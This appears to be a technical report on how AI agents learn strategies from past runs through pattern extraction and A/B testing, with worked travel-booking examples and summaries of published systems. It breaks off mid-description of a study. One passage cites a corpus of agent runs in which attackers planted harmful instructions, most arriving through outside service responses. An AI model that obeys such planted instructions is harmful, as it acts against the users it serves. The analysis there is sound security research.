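# A/B testing and pattern extraction: how AI agents learn better strategies from their own experience

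## How an agent can improve without retraining

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It reads the request, calls a tool such as a search engine, command line or booking system, reads the result, and continues from there. The model's responses depend on its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. Most people who run agents cannot or do not want to change the weights, but they can change the prompts, memory, tools and code around the model, which engineers call the harness. An agent can therefore improve without any change to its weights, and the improvements can come from a record of its own earlier runs.

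Agents that improve without retraining mostly use two techniques. In pattern extraction, a model reads the records of past runs and writes down what seemed to go with success. In an A/B test, the agent tries two ways of working on comparable tasks, keeps everything else the same, and chooses the one that succeeds more often. The two are easy to confuse because both produce advice like "do it this way, it works better", but an A/B test gives much stronger evidence for that advice.

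A customer might ask a travel-booking agent for a return flight from Lisbon to Oslo in the second week of May for under 300 euros. The agent could look up prices first and then check which dates suit the customer's calendar, or check the dates first. One line in the prompt can set the order, but it is harder to find out whether that line should be there.

### What can change while the weights stay fixed

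*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, represents an agent's behaviour as a probability, which in slightly simplified notation is π(a | I, o, m; θ). This is the probability that a model with weights θ picks a as its next action, given its standing instructions I, its current observation o, and whatever the harness has fetched from memory, m. With θ frozen, the agent can still act differently later if I or m changes. Since the choice of action is probabilistic, the same agent may also do two different things when given the same request twice, which causes much of the difficulty in comparing strategies.

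The harness includes more than instructions and memory. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides it into four parts. The first manages context, which is how much of the history the model receives at each turn and in what form. The second controls the run by limiting the number of turns, breaking loops and handing subtasks to helper agents. The third translates the model's output into real commands and formats the results. The fourth checks the work before the agent may stop. For the travel agent, these would be its notes on the customer, a cap on the number of searches, the flight-search tool, and a check that the booked dates match the requested ones. In this report, a strategy is any changeable part of the harness that steers what the agent does, from a single sentence to a block of code.

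Some systems let the agent edit these parts while it works. In *Prime Agent* (2026), the agent stores rules for behaviour in prompt notes, facts in memories, executable procedures in skills, and reusable roles in specifications for helper agents. The software records what prompted each edit and keeps the earlier versions, so a bad edit can be undone. The customer-service agent in *Learning on the Job* (2026) has tools to search its memory of earlier customers, save new lessons, and correct old ones that turned out to be incomplete.

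Reinforcement learning also uses scored runs to improve behaviour, but it does so by adjusting θ, which requires access to the weights. Nobody can read the resulting changes to the weights, whereas a person can read a harness edit and delete it. Developers can use the same runs for both methods. As Mitra and Saluja observe in *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (2026), model developers mostly turn agents' failures into training environments for the weights, and the run records in *Prime Agent* also serve as training data for later models.

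### Once round the loop

The travel agent searches prices for the Lisbon request and finds a cheap fare on the Tuesday. It then checks the calendar, sees that the customer is busy until Thursday, searches again, and books a flight for 340 euros. The harness records every observation, action and piece of reasoning, along with the outcome, and this record is called a trajectory. A verifier then scores the trajectory. In this case, it can be a small program that compares the booking with the requested dates and budget, and this run fails.

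A model then reads the trajectory, preferably along with many others, and writes a lesson, such as "check the traveller's dates before searching for prices." This lesson is the candidate, and the agent's current strategy, searching for prices first, is the incumbent. The agent runs both on comparable requests, and an acceptance rule decides whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. The agent uses the chosen strategy in the next batch of runs, which produces new trajectories, and the process repeats.

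Without scoring, the loop can make an agent worse. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Chen (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite expert-written skill documents without any task, run or judgement to guide them. Every model did worse with the rewritten skills on every benchmark, and after thirty rounds scores on SkillsBench had fallen by 15 points on average. The rewriting moved the documents closer to what the model would have written anyway, and the expert knowledge that the model lacked was lost first. There is therefore no reason to expect rewriting to improve an agent unless the process uses outcomes at some point.

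*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs the whole loop with one fixed model in every role. The agent works through a set of tasks, and the system labels each failure by what the verifier rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and which general habit lay behind it. The system then groups failures with identical labels. The same model proposes several small edits to its own harness, each aimed at one group, and the system reruns the tasks with each edit in place. One edit for MiniMax M2.5 added an instruction to create a first version of the required output file as early as possible. Another triggered an instruction, after 50 tool messages, to stop repeating a failed path.

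The grouping helps separate random slips, such as a mistyped search pattern, from real faults in the harness. Shah and Kathrotia point out that a single failed run mixes the two, so a model that reflects on one failure alone cannot tell them apart and writes a rule against an accident. Our travel agent's 340-euro booking might be such an accident, since the fare may have risen between the two searches.

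*Self-Harness* tests each proposed edit on two sets of tasks. The model proposing the edits sees failures only from the first set. An edit is accepted if the number of solved tasks falls on neither set and rises on at least one. Zhang and colleagues call the second set "held-out", but it is a selection set because its scores help decide which edits survive. A clean measure of the final gain requires a set that plays no part in proposing or choosing edits.

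### Watching and changing

Suppose the travel agent has had no instruction about whether to check dates or prices first, and has followed whatever order each request suggested. After 100 runs (invented for this example), a model reads the trajectories and finds that the agent succeeded in 36 of the 50 runs in which it checked dates first, and in 24 of the 50 in which it checked prices first. Checking dates first seems better, with a success rate 24 percentage points higher. The next step is to divide the runs by the kind of request.

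| Request | Dates first | Prices first |
|---|---|---|
| Customer names fixed dates | 32 of 40 succeed | 8 of 10 succeed |
| Customer is flexible | 4 of 10 succeed | 16 of 40 succeed |
| All requests | 36 of 50 succeed | 24 of 50 succeed |

The agent succeeds 80% of the time when dates are fixed and 40% of the time when they are flexible, whether or not it checks the dates first, so the order has no effect. Runs that begin with the dates succeed more often because customers who name their dates make easier requests and also make the agent more likely to check dates first. The pattern is useful for prediction, since a run that began with the dates probably succeeded, but it is a bad reason to change the prompt.

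An A/B test makes the order independent of the request. The harness picks an order at random for each request, or runs both orders on copies of every request, so that both orders get the same mix of easy and hard requests. Both would then succeed about 60% of the time. The acceptance rule depends on what would happen if the agent acted differently. An A/B test measures this, whereas observation only shows which of the agent's past actions went with success. Pattern extraction is still useful for generating hypotheses about which of the thousands of possible changes are worth testing.

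The same problem occurs in real logs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined a corpus of agent runs in which attackers had planted harmful instructions, and found that 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived through responses from outside services. But the benchmark's builders had put the attack in a service response in 84.6% of the classifiable tasks, so the figure is not evidence that agents are especially vulnerable to that route. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15 with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, where 1 means no difference.

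*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested hypotheses about why agents' runs had failed. A model (GPT-4o, now an old one) read the logs of failed runs and named the step that seemed to have gone wrong. The system then went back to that step, edited the plan or the message, and let the agents continue from there, three times for each edit. It tested 234 diagnoses this way across three sets of web-research tasks. For 49 of them, the edit led to success in at least two of the three runs. For 46, the agents carried out the edit faithfully and still made almost no progress, so the diagnosis was wrong. Another 16 brought partial progress, and 123 stayed undecided, often because the agents failed to carry out the edit at all. One of the wrong diagnoses blamed an agent for not finding a data file that it had already opened. When told to open the file, the agent did so and failed again.

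These counts probably overstate the diagnoses' accuracy a little. Agents sometimes succeed on a second try without any edit, and the main results of Ma and colleagues don't include a comparison with plain reruns. Even so, about half the diagnoses failed the test, although they all came from a model that had the whole log.

Mitra and Saluja tested 12 candidate lessons for a customer-service agent, a small model with fixed weights, by switching each lesson on or off at random across 20,400 decisions in synthetic conversations. The agent sometimes has to change both the items in an order and the delivery address. The lesson "Change the address first", which is similar to the travel example, raised accuracy by 4.7 points (90% credible interval 4.0 to 5.4). Four other lessons told the agent to ask or confirm once more, and each did harm in at least one kind of case, even though such advice sounds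 sensible.

However, a test only shows that a lesson works under the conditions of that test. Fixing the order of steps at one decision, for example, may not change how the whole conversation ends. Mitra and Saluja also ran full customer conversations with the larger sets of lessons from which these candidates came. The number of conversations in which the agent changed the items before the address fell from 6 to 0. But its success rate was 81.6%, compared with 82.9% without lessons, a difference well within the noise.

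Interventions have practical costs too. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that most methods for explaining agent failures still infer the cause from recorded runs, partly because an intervention needs an environment that one can alter and replay. Nobody wants a travel agent to buy the same ticket forty times as an experiment, so the test needs a simulated booking system. And "only one thing differs" is harder to arrange than it sounds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of a simulated environment whose tools fail at random, and restored them. At a 20% failure rate the restored copies behaved differently from the live run in 20 of 24 cases, because the snapshot lacked the current position in the stream of random numbers. (The final grades did not differ in any case, so how much this matters in practice is unknown.)

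### How much chance there is in a success rate

Suppose the travel agent runs an A/B test with 20 requests in each arm. Starting with prices succeeds 12 times, and starting with dates succeeds 14 times. With so few requests, a difference of two could easily be chance, so the agent can't yet tell which order works better.

A success rate from a limited number of runs is an estimate, and its standard error measures how far such estimates typically fall from the true rate. If the true rate is p and the agent makes n independent runs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.6 and n = 20, this is √(0.24/20), or about 11 percentage points. An agent with a true success rate of 60% averages 12 successes in 20 runs, and 14 successes, or 70%, is less than one standard error above that. Such an agent gets exactly 12 successes in about 18% of batches of 20 and exactly 14 in about 12%, so the two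 results barely differ as evidence about the agent.

Comparing two arms is even less reliable because both estimates have sampling error. The standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single estimate, or about 15 points, which is larger than the observed difference of 10 points. Two identical strategies, each with a true success rate of 60%, will differ by two or more successes in 63% of such tests. Under greedy acceptance, which keeps any candidate with a higher measured score, the travel agent would adopt a worthless change about 44% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

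Agents' measured scores vary about as much as the formula predicts. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents in twelve configurations, ten times each on the same 500 software repair tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. Although nothing changed between repetitions, each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the model's temperature to 0, which in theory removes the randomness from its choice of words, did not help. Runs diverged early, often within the first few percent of the text, and the small differences grew into different approaches to the task.

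One of those configurations solved 31.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs. The formula gives a higher figure, 2.1 points for 500 tasks at that rate, because it also includes the random variation from which tasks are drawn, while Bjarnason and colleagues repeated the same tasks in every run. An A/B test that gives both strategies the same tasks also removes that part of the variation.

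An agent's score on a single task varies far more between runs than its average across tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) describes a less extreme version in web agents, where two runs with nearly the same overall success rate can have different results on a good share of the individual tasks. A model that extracts lessons by comparing a successful run with a failed one will therefore often be explaining a difference that was due to chance.

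### Early history

A/B testing is older than language models. Web companies adopted it on a large scale in the 2000s, sending visitors at random to one of two versions of a page and comparing how many clicked or bought. The same logic applies to agents, but each trial is a complete run that somebody has to pay for, whereas a busy website gets many thousands of visitors a day at almost no cost per trial.

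Pattern extraction took shape in 2023 in three systems. Reflexion had the agent write a critique of its failed attempt and read it before trying again. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) reports that Reflexion solved 91% of a set of short programming problems at the first submission, against 80% for the GPT-4 model of the time. Voyager played the game Minecraft and saved each routine that worked as a small program with a description, to reuse later. Du reports that it collected 3.3 times as many distinct items as earlier agents and advanced through the game's technologies up to 15.3 times as fast. ExpeL compared failed and successful attempts across a set of training tasks and drew from them a list of general insights, which the agent consulted on new tasks. ReasoningBank and other current methods build on ExpeL's approach of learning from many attempts together instead of one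 at a time.

None of the three agents ran a controlled comparison before keeping a lesson. Voyager came closest, since it checked that a new routine worked in the game before storing it, but a routine can work and still be worse than the one the agent already had.

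## Extracting patterns from past runs

To learn from past runs, an agent must choose which trajectories to keep, label them as good or bad, turn them into lessons, keep the lessons organized, and find the right one for each new task. ExpeL covers all of these steps, and the later designs are easiest to understand as changes to it.

### Which runs to keep

In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) let an agent attempt each task in a training set, with a fixed number of retries. After each failure, the agent wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong, and it read all its reflections on that task before trying again. Once it succeeded, it moved on to the next task. Every attempt went into a pool, including the failures.

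The retries give the agent more successes to learn from, and they also produce pairs of failed and successful trajectories for the same task. Pairs avoid the problem in the travel agent's logs, because the task's difficulty can't explain why one run succeeded and the other failed. Zhao and colleagues also worked only in deterministic environments, where the same actions always have the same results, so the cause must be in the agent's behaviour. On a real booking site, the fare can change between attempts. Even in a deterministic environment, two long runs usually differ in many places, and the pair alone does not show which difference mattered.

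Agent Workflow Memory, a 2024 system for web agents, learns only from successful runs. Each of these contains a complete route to the goal, while an agent that learned from failed runs might copy their mistakes. *ReasoningBank* (Yan and Lee, 2026) objects that this approach misses what an agent could learn from its failures, and presents a system that uses both successful and failed runs.

Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, sort runs more finely. Their example is an agent that shops online. In one run, it checks the cart, address and payment method before starting the checkout, and succeeds without trouble. This yields a "strategy" lesson. In another, it tries to check out without a payment method, gets an error, adds one and succeeds, which yields a "recovery" lesson. In a third, it successfully empties the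 cart by removing items one at a time, although a single command would have done it. This yields an "optimization" lesson, which is to use the single command. A system that sorted runs only into successes and failures would group all three together, and might well learn from the last one to remove items one at a time.

### How to label them

In a benchmark, a program usually decides whether a run succeeded, but an agent at work often has no such verifier. ReasoningBank uses a model to judge each trajectory, and Yan and Lee of Google report that the method still works well when some of these judgements are wrong. Fang and colleagues' system uses an outside verdict where there is one, and otherwise infers the outcome from the agent's own reasoning, for example from a remark that it has noticed an error. An agent that doesn't notice its mistake won't make such a remark, so some of its failures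 will be counted as successes.

A label of success or failure also says little about how the run went. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Feedback*, therefore score each trajectory τ with a loss, where lower is better:

L(τ) = (1 − y) + (1 − PQ(τ))

Here y is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise. PQ measures the quality of the process, based on the number of steps, invalid actions, loops, and how far the agent got before its first error. For example, a direct success with a PQ of 0.9 has a loss of 0.1, while a wandering success with a PQ of 0.3 has a loss of 0.7. A failed run that went well until near the end, with a PQ of 0.8, has a loss of 1.2. As long as PQ stays between 0 and 1, no failure can have a lower loss than a success, so PQ only affects the ranking among runs with the same outcome. The system, TQG-Exp, uses this ranking to choose which runs a model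 should learn from. It gives priority to successes with a low loss and presents them alongside informative failures or clumsy successes.

### Writing a lesson from one run

The simplest method is to give a model one trajectory and ask what lessons to draw from it. ReasoningBank does this with separate instructions for successes and failures. After a success, the model explains why the approach worked, and after a failure, it explains what went wrong and how to prevent it. Each lesson has a title, a short description and a content field with the reasoning or procedure. In Yan and Lee's web browsing example, an agent that learned only from successes might store the instruction to click the "Load More" button. From a failure, it might learn to check first which page it is on, because some pages keep loading forever.

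In long runs, an agent's mistake often comes well before the error message. Fang and colleagues point out that when an agent fails at step 15, the bad decision may have come at step 3. Their system has a model work backwards from the error to distinguish the immediate cause, the recent decisions that made it possible, and the root cause. In the shop, the immediate cause might be a missing payment method, and the root cause might be that the agent never checked what the checkout requires. Even with these categories, the diagnosis is still a model's interpretation of a log, and such interpretations often failed when Ma and colleagues tested them.

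Fang and colleagues also cut long runs into parts. In one of their tasks, the agent must name the artist that Spotify recommends most often to the user. A model divides the run into finding the right commands, logging in, fetching the recommended songs page by page, and counting the artists. It then writes two to four lessons for each part. A lesson about the whole task is useful for little besides Spotify recommendations, but a lesson about logging in may later help the agent change a phone alarm, which also requires fetching a password.

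### Contrasting several runs

ExpeL has a model compare a failed run with a successful run of the same task to find what the agent did wrong in one and right in the other. The model also compares successful runs from different tasks to find good practices that they share. In both cases, ExpeL prompts the model to write general rules that do not mention the particular runs.

Training-Free GRPO (2025) extends the comparison from a pair to a group. Its name comes from group relative policy optimisation, a method of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts the same task several times. If attempt i earns a reward of rᵢ, the method calculates how much better it was than the rest of the group:

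Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of four attempts earn a reward of 1 and the other two earn 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the successes get A = +1 and the failures get A = −1. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. If all four succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. Training-Free GRPO also uses a group of attempts but doesn't change the weights. A model summarises each attempt, compares the better ones with the worse ones, and describes in words what set them apart, instead of calculating A. The description becomes a lesson in a library that the agent reads in later attempts.

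A group of runs is better evidence than a pair because an irrelevant habit is less likely to match every outcome by chance. If a habit has no effect on the outcome and appears at random in half of all runs, there is a one in four chance that it will appear in the success and not the failure of a pair. With two successes and two failures, the chance that it will appear in both successes and neither failure falls to one in sixteen. But a long trajectory can contain dozens of such habits, so even in a group of four, a few will usually fit by chance and look to the model like explanations.

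ReasoningBank can also compare several attempts at the same request. Yan and Lee report that with five attempts per request, its success rate on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, rose by another 3%. This requires five runs per request, though the customer needs only one.

### What form the lesson takes

ExpeL stores short general rules, while Agent Workflow Memory stores workflows, which are sequences of steps with blanks for the details that change. A workflow for booking a flight might be "enter {origin} and {destination}, choose {dates}, sort by price, open the cheapest result". The agent can follow it almost mechanically, as long as the site still works that way.

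Fang and colleagues store each lesson with numbered steps, the situation that should trigger it, a priority, the identifier of the run it came from, and sometimes an example of what not to do. A developer who doubts a lesson can use the identifier to look up the original run, or to check whether the same failure still occurs now that the agent has the lesson. Their system also writes some lessons in both a narrow and a broad form. From one failed checkout, it can produce a rule about payment methods in online shops and a broader rule to check all the requirements of an operation before starting it. The narrow rule is more precise when the situation matches, while the broad one can apply in an app the agent has never used.

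### Merging and deleting lessons

Lessons accumulate quickly, and many repeat or contradict each other. In ExpeL, the model reads the existing list with each new set of runs and can add a rule, edit one, vote for one or vote against one. A new rule starts with a count of two. An edit or a vote in favour raises the count by one, a vote against lowers it by one, and ExpeL deletes a rule when its count reaches zero. Two votes against therefore remove a new rule, but a rule that later comparisons have often confirmed can survive several. Zhao and colleagues chose this design because even successful trajectories can contain poor decisions and mislead the model. The votes are still only the model's opinions about whether a rule fits the runs, because nobody has tried the task with and without the rule.

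Agentic Context Engineering (2025) treats the whole collection as a playbook of separate short entries. One model role works on the tasks, another reads the trajectories and draws lessons from them, and a third turns those lessons into small edits. Ordinary code then applies the edits and leaves the rest of the text unchanged, so no model has to rewrite the whole playbook. The skill documents in Chen's experiments lost their expert knowledge through such full rewrites. Wrong entries can still get into the playbook, but they are easier to find and remove.

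ReasoningBank adds each new lesson to the end, and Yan and Lee leave better merging methods to future work. Only adding lessons can do harm when the world changes. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, describes a test in which facts changed after agents had recorded them. An agent that could only add to its memory scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31. Letting the newest entry overwrite the old one also scored 0.21, so trusting the latest note didn't solve the problem.

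Fang and colleagues use a longer procedure. A model first rewrites the description of each subtask in general terms, so that "Retrieve Spotify password for john.doe@email.com" becomes "Retrieve service account credentials". The system then groups descriptions with nearly the same meaning, and a model merges the lessons within each group. When two lessons conflict, one from a successful run takes precedence over one from a failed run. This rule favours lessons from easy tasks, such as bookings for customers with fixed dates.

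Agents that share one memory can also damage each other's work. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes a contract analysis in which agents updated a shared table at the same time, and only 41 of the 57 required facts survived. When the system rebuilt the memory with one page for each contract, all 57 were present.

### Finding the right lesson later

In ExpeL, the agent reads the full list of rules before every task, which works only while the list is short. It also gets a few successful trajectories from similar tasks as examples. To find them, the harness turns each task description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then picks the trajectories whose task embeddings are closest to the new task's.

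Most larger systems retrieve the lessons themselves in this way. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Fang and colleagues set a minimum similarity, typically between 0.5 and 0.7, and then take the five to ten best matches. The minimum is hard to choose. At 0.85, "I want an Amazon Prime membership" may fail to match "Sign me up for Amazon Prime". At 0.6 or below, advice about booking a flight to New York may turn up when the agent has to update a calendar. A model can select the lessons instead, and will link a checkout to payment even if the request never mentions paying, but this adds a model call to every task.

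A lesson can also be stored in memory but never reach the agent. Lorica describes a harness that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but chose only six memory entries before the agent saw the task. The right rule was among them on 40 of the 154 occasions when a puzzle returned and its rule was available. An agent with such a memory looks as if it hasn't learned, even though the stored lesson may be good.

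Similarity says nothing about whether a lesson helps. TQG-Exp therefore learns a utility for each one. For every training task, it makes one group of runs without stored lessons and another with them. The average loss in each group, plus the share of runs that failed, gives the group's loss, so failures count double. The system rescales the losses to lie between 0 and 1 and calculates the advantage A, the loss without lessons minus the loss with them. It then updates the utility u of the lessons that it had retrieved:

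u ← (1 − β)u + βA

The constant β sets how much weight the newest comparison gets. When the agent later looks for lessons, it ranks them by a weighted sum of similarity and utility. With equal weights, a lesson with similarity 0.8 and utility 0 scores 0.40, while one with similarity 0.7 and utility 0.2 scores 0.45 and ranks first. The formula also adds a bonus for lessons the agent has rarely tried, because otherwise the agent might never try a new lesson and find out whether it helps.

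This is close to an A/B test inside the extraction pipeline, with the lessons as the only intended difference between the groups. But it tests all the retrieved lessons together, so a useless lesson can get credit for the effect of a good one. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, TQG-Exp succeeded in 85.3% of runs on average, compared with 80.8% for MemRL, the best of the other methods Zhang and colleagues tried. MemRL also learns utilities, but it stores whole trajectories instead of lessons, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to the process score.

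### A worked example

Suppose the travel agent has made four runs (these runs and the numbers that follow are invented). The verifier compares each booking with the customer's request, budget and calendar.

| Run | Request | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lisbon to Oslo, second week of May, under 300 euros | Found a cheap Tuesday fare, then saw that the customer was busy until Thursday, searched again and booked for 340 euros | Failed: over budget |
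| 2 | The same | Read the calendar, searched only from Thursday on, and booked for 285 euros | Succeeded |
| 3 | Porto to Vienna, a weekend in June, under 250 euros | Booked the cheapest weekend for 210 euros without reading the calendar | Failed: clashed with a wedding |
| 4 | Madrid to Rome, any three days in July, under 200 euros | Asked for the July calendar and got an error, because the tool returns at most 14 days; asked again in three parts, searched the free days and booked for 180 euros | Succeeded |

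Runs 1 and 2 had the same request, and a model comparing them would find that the agent read the calendar early in one and late in the other. Run 3 looks like a worse case of the mistake in run 1, and run 4 has the same order of steps as run 2. The model would probably write: "When the customer has not fixed a travel day, read the calendar before searching for fares." Run 4 also contains a recovery, which gives a second lesson: "If the calendar tool rejects a long period, ask for 14 days at a time."

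With the kind of fields that Fang and colleagues use, and a count as in ExpeL, the harness might store the first lesson like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | Read the calendar before searching for fares |
| Use when | The customer names a period but no exact travel day |
| Steps | Read the calendar for the whole period; list the free days; search fares for those days only; book the cheapest that fits the budget |
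| Avoid | Choosing a fare first and checking the calendar afterwards |
| Kind | Strategy |
| Sources | Runs 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| Count | 2 |

A new customer in Lisbon asks for a long weekend in Berlin sometime in September, for under 200 euros. The harness compares the request with the "use when" field of every lesson. The similarity is 0.72 for the lesson above, 0.56 for the one about the calendar tool, and 0.31 for a lesson about spelling passengers' names as in their passports. The minimum is 0.5, so the harness adds the first two to the prompt. The agent reads the September calendar in three parts, finds two free weekends, and searches for fares on those.

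The wording of the "use when" field strongly affects when the lesson comes up. If the harness had filed the lesson under the original request, it might have come up mainly for customers who wanted something in Oslo. The lesson is worded confidently, but the fare to Oslo may have fallen before run 2, in which case the order of the steps did not affect the result.

### Reviewing many sessions between tasks

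In the methods so far, the agent mostly writes its lessons soon after a run, before it is clear which of them will be useful. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) starts from this problem. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its process for reviewing old sessions while the agent is idle "dreaming". According to Techzine's *Anthropic introduces “dreaming” for Claude Managed Agents*, the process searches many sessions, from several agents, for recurring mistakes and for methods that repeatedly give better results, then reorganises the memory. Developers decide how often it runs and whether a person must review its changes before they take effect.

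*에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (Park, 2026), a Korean account of Anthropic's article, describes four layers of memory. The transcripts are the full record of past sessions. The notes hold what the agent thought important at the time. A wiki of linked pages organizes information from many sessions by topic, and a short text goes into the prompt at the start of every session. Dreaming works across these layers by correcting notes against the transcripts, removing duplicates, and choosing what goes into the prompt.

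IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* reports that Anthropic sees a memory as a kind of prediction, because an agent stores a rule when it expects to need it again. The company tested this with the video game Pokémon Red, in which players collect badges as they advance, and Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes the results. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, recorded almost everything, often creating a new file for each battle, object or character. After about 10,000 steps, it had one badge and 413 files containing nearly a million characters of notes. At one point it spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, kept ten files with about 43,000 characters and won four badges. It recorded the strategies it had tried and the rules it had worked out, but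 left out what it could read off the screen, such as its money or position.

Anthropic credits Fable 5's lead to its selective notes, but the two games aren't enough to show that. Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that each model played only once and that the manufacturer itself described the runs. Fable 5 is also a much newer model, which would probably have played better with any notes. A fairer test would give the same model two different sets of notes.

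Another of Anthropic's Pokémon experiments comes closer to that. Claude had to cross a cave with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. It used a nearby building as a landmark, but its notes placed the building on the eastern side when it was on the western side, so whenever Claude left the building, it believed it had already crossed the cave. Qubit reports that the run with the wrong note fell off the same ledge three times and never reached the next city. Anthropic then ran dreaming on the same notes, and Claude compared them with the exact record of the session, found the mistake and corrected it. With the corrected note, it went straight back into the cave and reached the city in just under 2,000 steps. There was still only one run of each kind, but it is easy to see how the error caused the failure, which makes this better evidence than the badges.

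Anthropic also measured memory on a series of database questions, where Claude received the correct answer after each question and could leave notes for the next. Park reports average scores of 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without it for Claude Opus 5.5, and 0.833 and 0.644 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. These are Anthropic's own results, and the conditions were more favourable than in most real work, where agents rarely learn the right answer after every attempt. The instructions for taking notes can matter as much as the memory. Lorica reports that an older model's score in one experiment rose from 0.364 to 0.641 when it received more explicit instructions, while stronger models often did better with broad goals than with detailed rules. A prompt for writing lessons may therefore need to be revised whenever the model changes.

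The wiki had more mixed results. In a test on about 350,000 company documents, Claude built a wiki by dreaming over its past sessions and then answered 25 questions. IT之家 reports that the answers met 13% of the grading criteria when the wiki was built from 2 sessions and 48% when it was built from 128. Ordinary search met 53% or 54%, depending on the account, and the wiki and search together met 61%. With only 25 questions, that gain of seven or eight points over search alone is weak evidence that adding the wiki helps. Park adds that building and maintaining the wiki takes extra computation, and that the wiki brought no clear benefit on a task where a single document usually held the answer.

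### From raw record to executable skill

Lessons differ in how abstract they are, and Luo and colleagues distinguish three stages. In storage, the memory holds the trajectories, one entry for each run. In reflection, a model corrects or annotates a single trajectory. In what they call experience, a model compresses a batch of similar trajectories into a set of rules K, which omits some detail and is much shorter than the batch: |K| ≪ Σ|τ|, where |τ| is the length of a trajectory.

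The raw record keeps everything the harness captured, including details that nobody knew would matter. But the agent has to find the relevant part among thousands of lines. Luo and colleagues also note that agents tend to follow old successful trajectories closely, even when a small change in the situation makes them unsuitable. For example, an agent that reads the record of run 2 might search from Thursday on because the customer in that run was busy until then.

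In a reflection on that run, the model would write that reading the calendar first avoided a useless search. The reflection is quicker to read, but it depends on the model having found the right cause. It leaves out other possible causes, such as the falling fare, so later readers won't consider them.

A rule drawn from several runs also leaves out details of those runs that show when the advice applies. "Read the calendar before searching for fares" omits the fact that all four customers had left the travel day open, so the agent may apply it to someone who has named an exact day and doesn't want it looking through their calendar. The "use when" field restores part of that context. A workflow such as those in Agent Workflow Memory keeps the order of the steps but not the reasons for them, so the agent has little guidance when a step doesn't work.

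The executable skill, a program like those that Voyager saved in Minecraft, is furthest from the record. For the travel agent, it might be a function that takes a customer and a period and returns the free days, requesting 14 days at a time from the calendar tool. It performs the same steps on every call and takes very little compute, and a developer can test it automatically. But the model no longer makes the decisions inside it, so if the calendar tool starts to reject requests for more than seven days, the function fails. An agent reading the same advice as a sentence might see the error and request shorter periods.

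An agent can keep more than one of these forms. Microsoft's memory system *Memora* stores detailed content but searches for it through short abstract descriptions. Microsoft claims that this uses up to 98% fewer tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads, than other approaches. Links back to the source also help. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log that shows which agent and session each memory came from. Old transcripts are worth keeping even after the agent has extracted lessons from them, although they take up storage. Claude could correct its note about the building only because it still had the record of the session in which it made the mistake.

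## Why extracted lessons can be wrong

A model can draw the wrong lesson even when the harness records every outcome correctly. For example, the travel agent's rule about reading the calendar before searching for fares could be wrong for several reasons. The fare to Oslo may have dropped between the first run and the second (chance). The agent may tend to read the calendar first when a request is easy (confounding). The first run may have failed for another reason, such as a search that left out the cheapest airline (misdiagnosis). Or the rule may suit customers who leave the day open but annoy those who don't (over-generalisation). One lesson can contain several of these errors.

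### Chance

Suppose an agent exports sales records every night using one of two tools. The first has succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and the second in 145 of 240. The agent picks the first tool, and the export fails because a server is briefly unavailable. The failure lowers that tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, which is still well above the other tool's 60.4%. The agent made the right choice and should make it again tomorrow. Concluding from the failure that the choice was wrong would be what psychologists call outcome bias, judging a decision by its result instead of by the information available at the time.

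Agents can make this mistake often. A tool that works 84% of the time still fails in about 16 of every 100 runs, and an agent that reflects on every failure will write a lesson each time about a choice that needed no correction.

The two export tools come from *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), which tests whether lessons carry chance results into later decisions. Nakayashiki built 256 artificial situations, or "worlds", each with a routine task, two interchangeable tools and a log of each tool's last few hundred runs. The better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. In a scripted previous run, an agent used one of the tools, and Nakayashiki decided whether the run succeeded or hit a temporary error. A model then wrote a lesson from that run, following slightly adapted instructions from ReasoningBank, which differ for successes and failures.

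Then a new session of the same model had to name the tool it would use first in the next run. It could see the log, the result of the previous run and one memory entry, which was either the lesson or a control, such as an irrelevant fact about the task. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers in total, and Nakayashiki published the analysis plan before collecting them.

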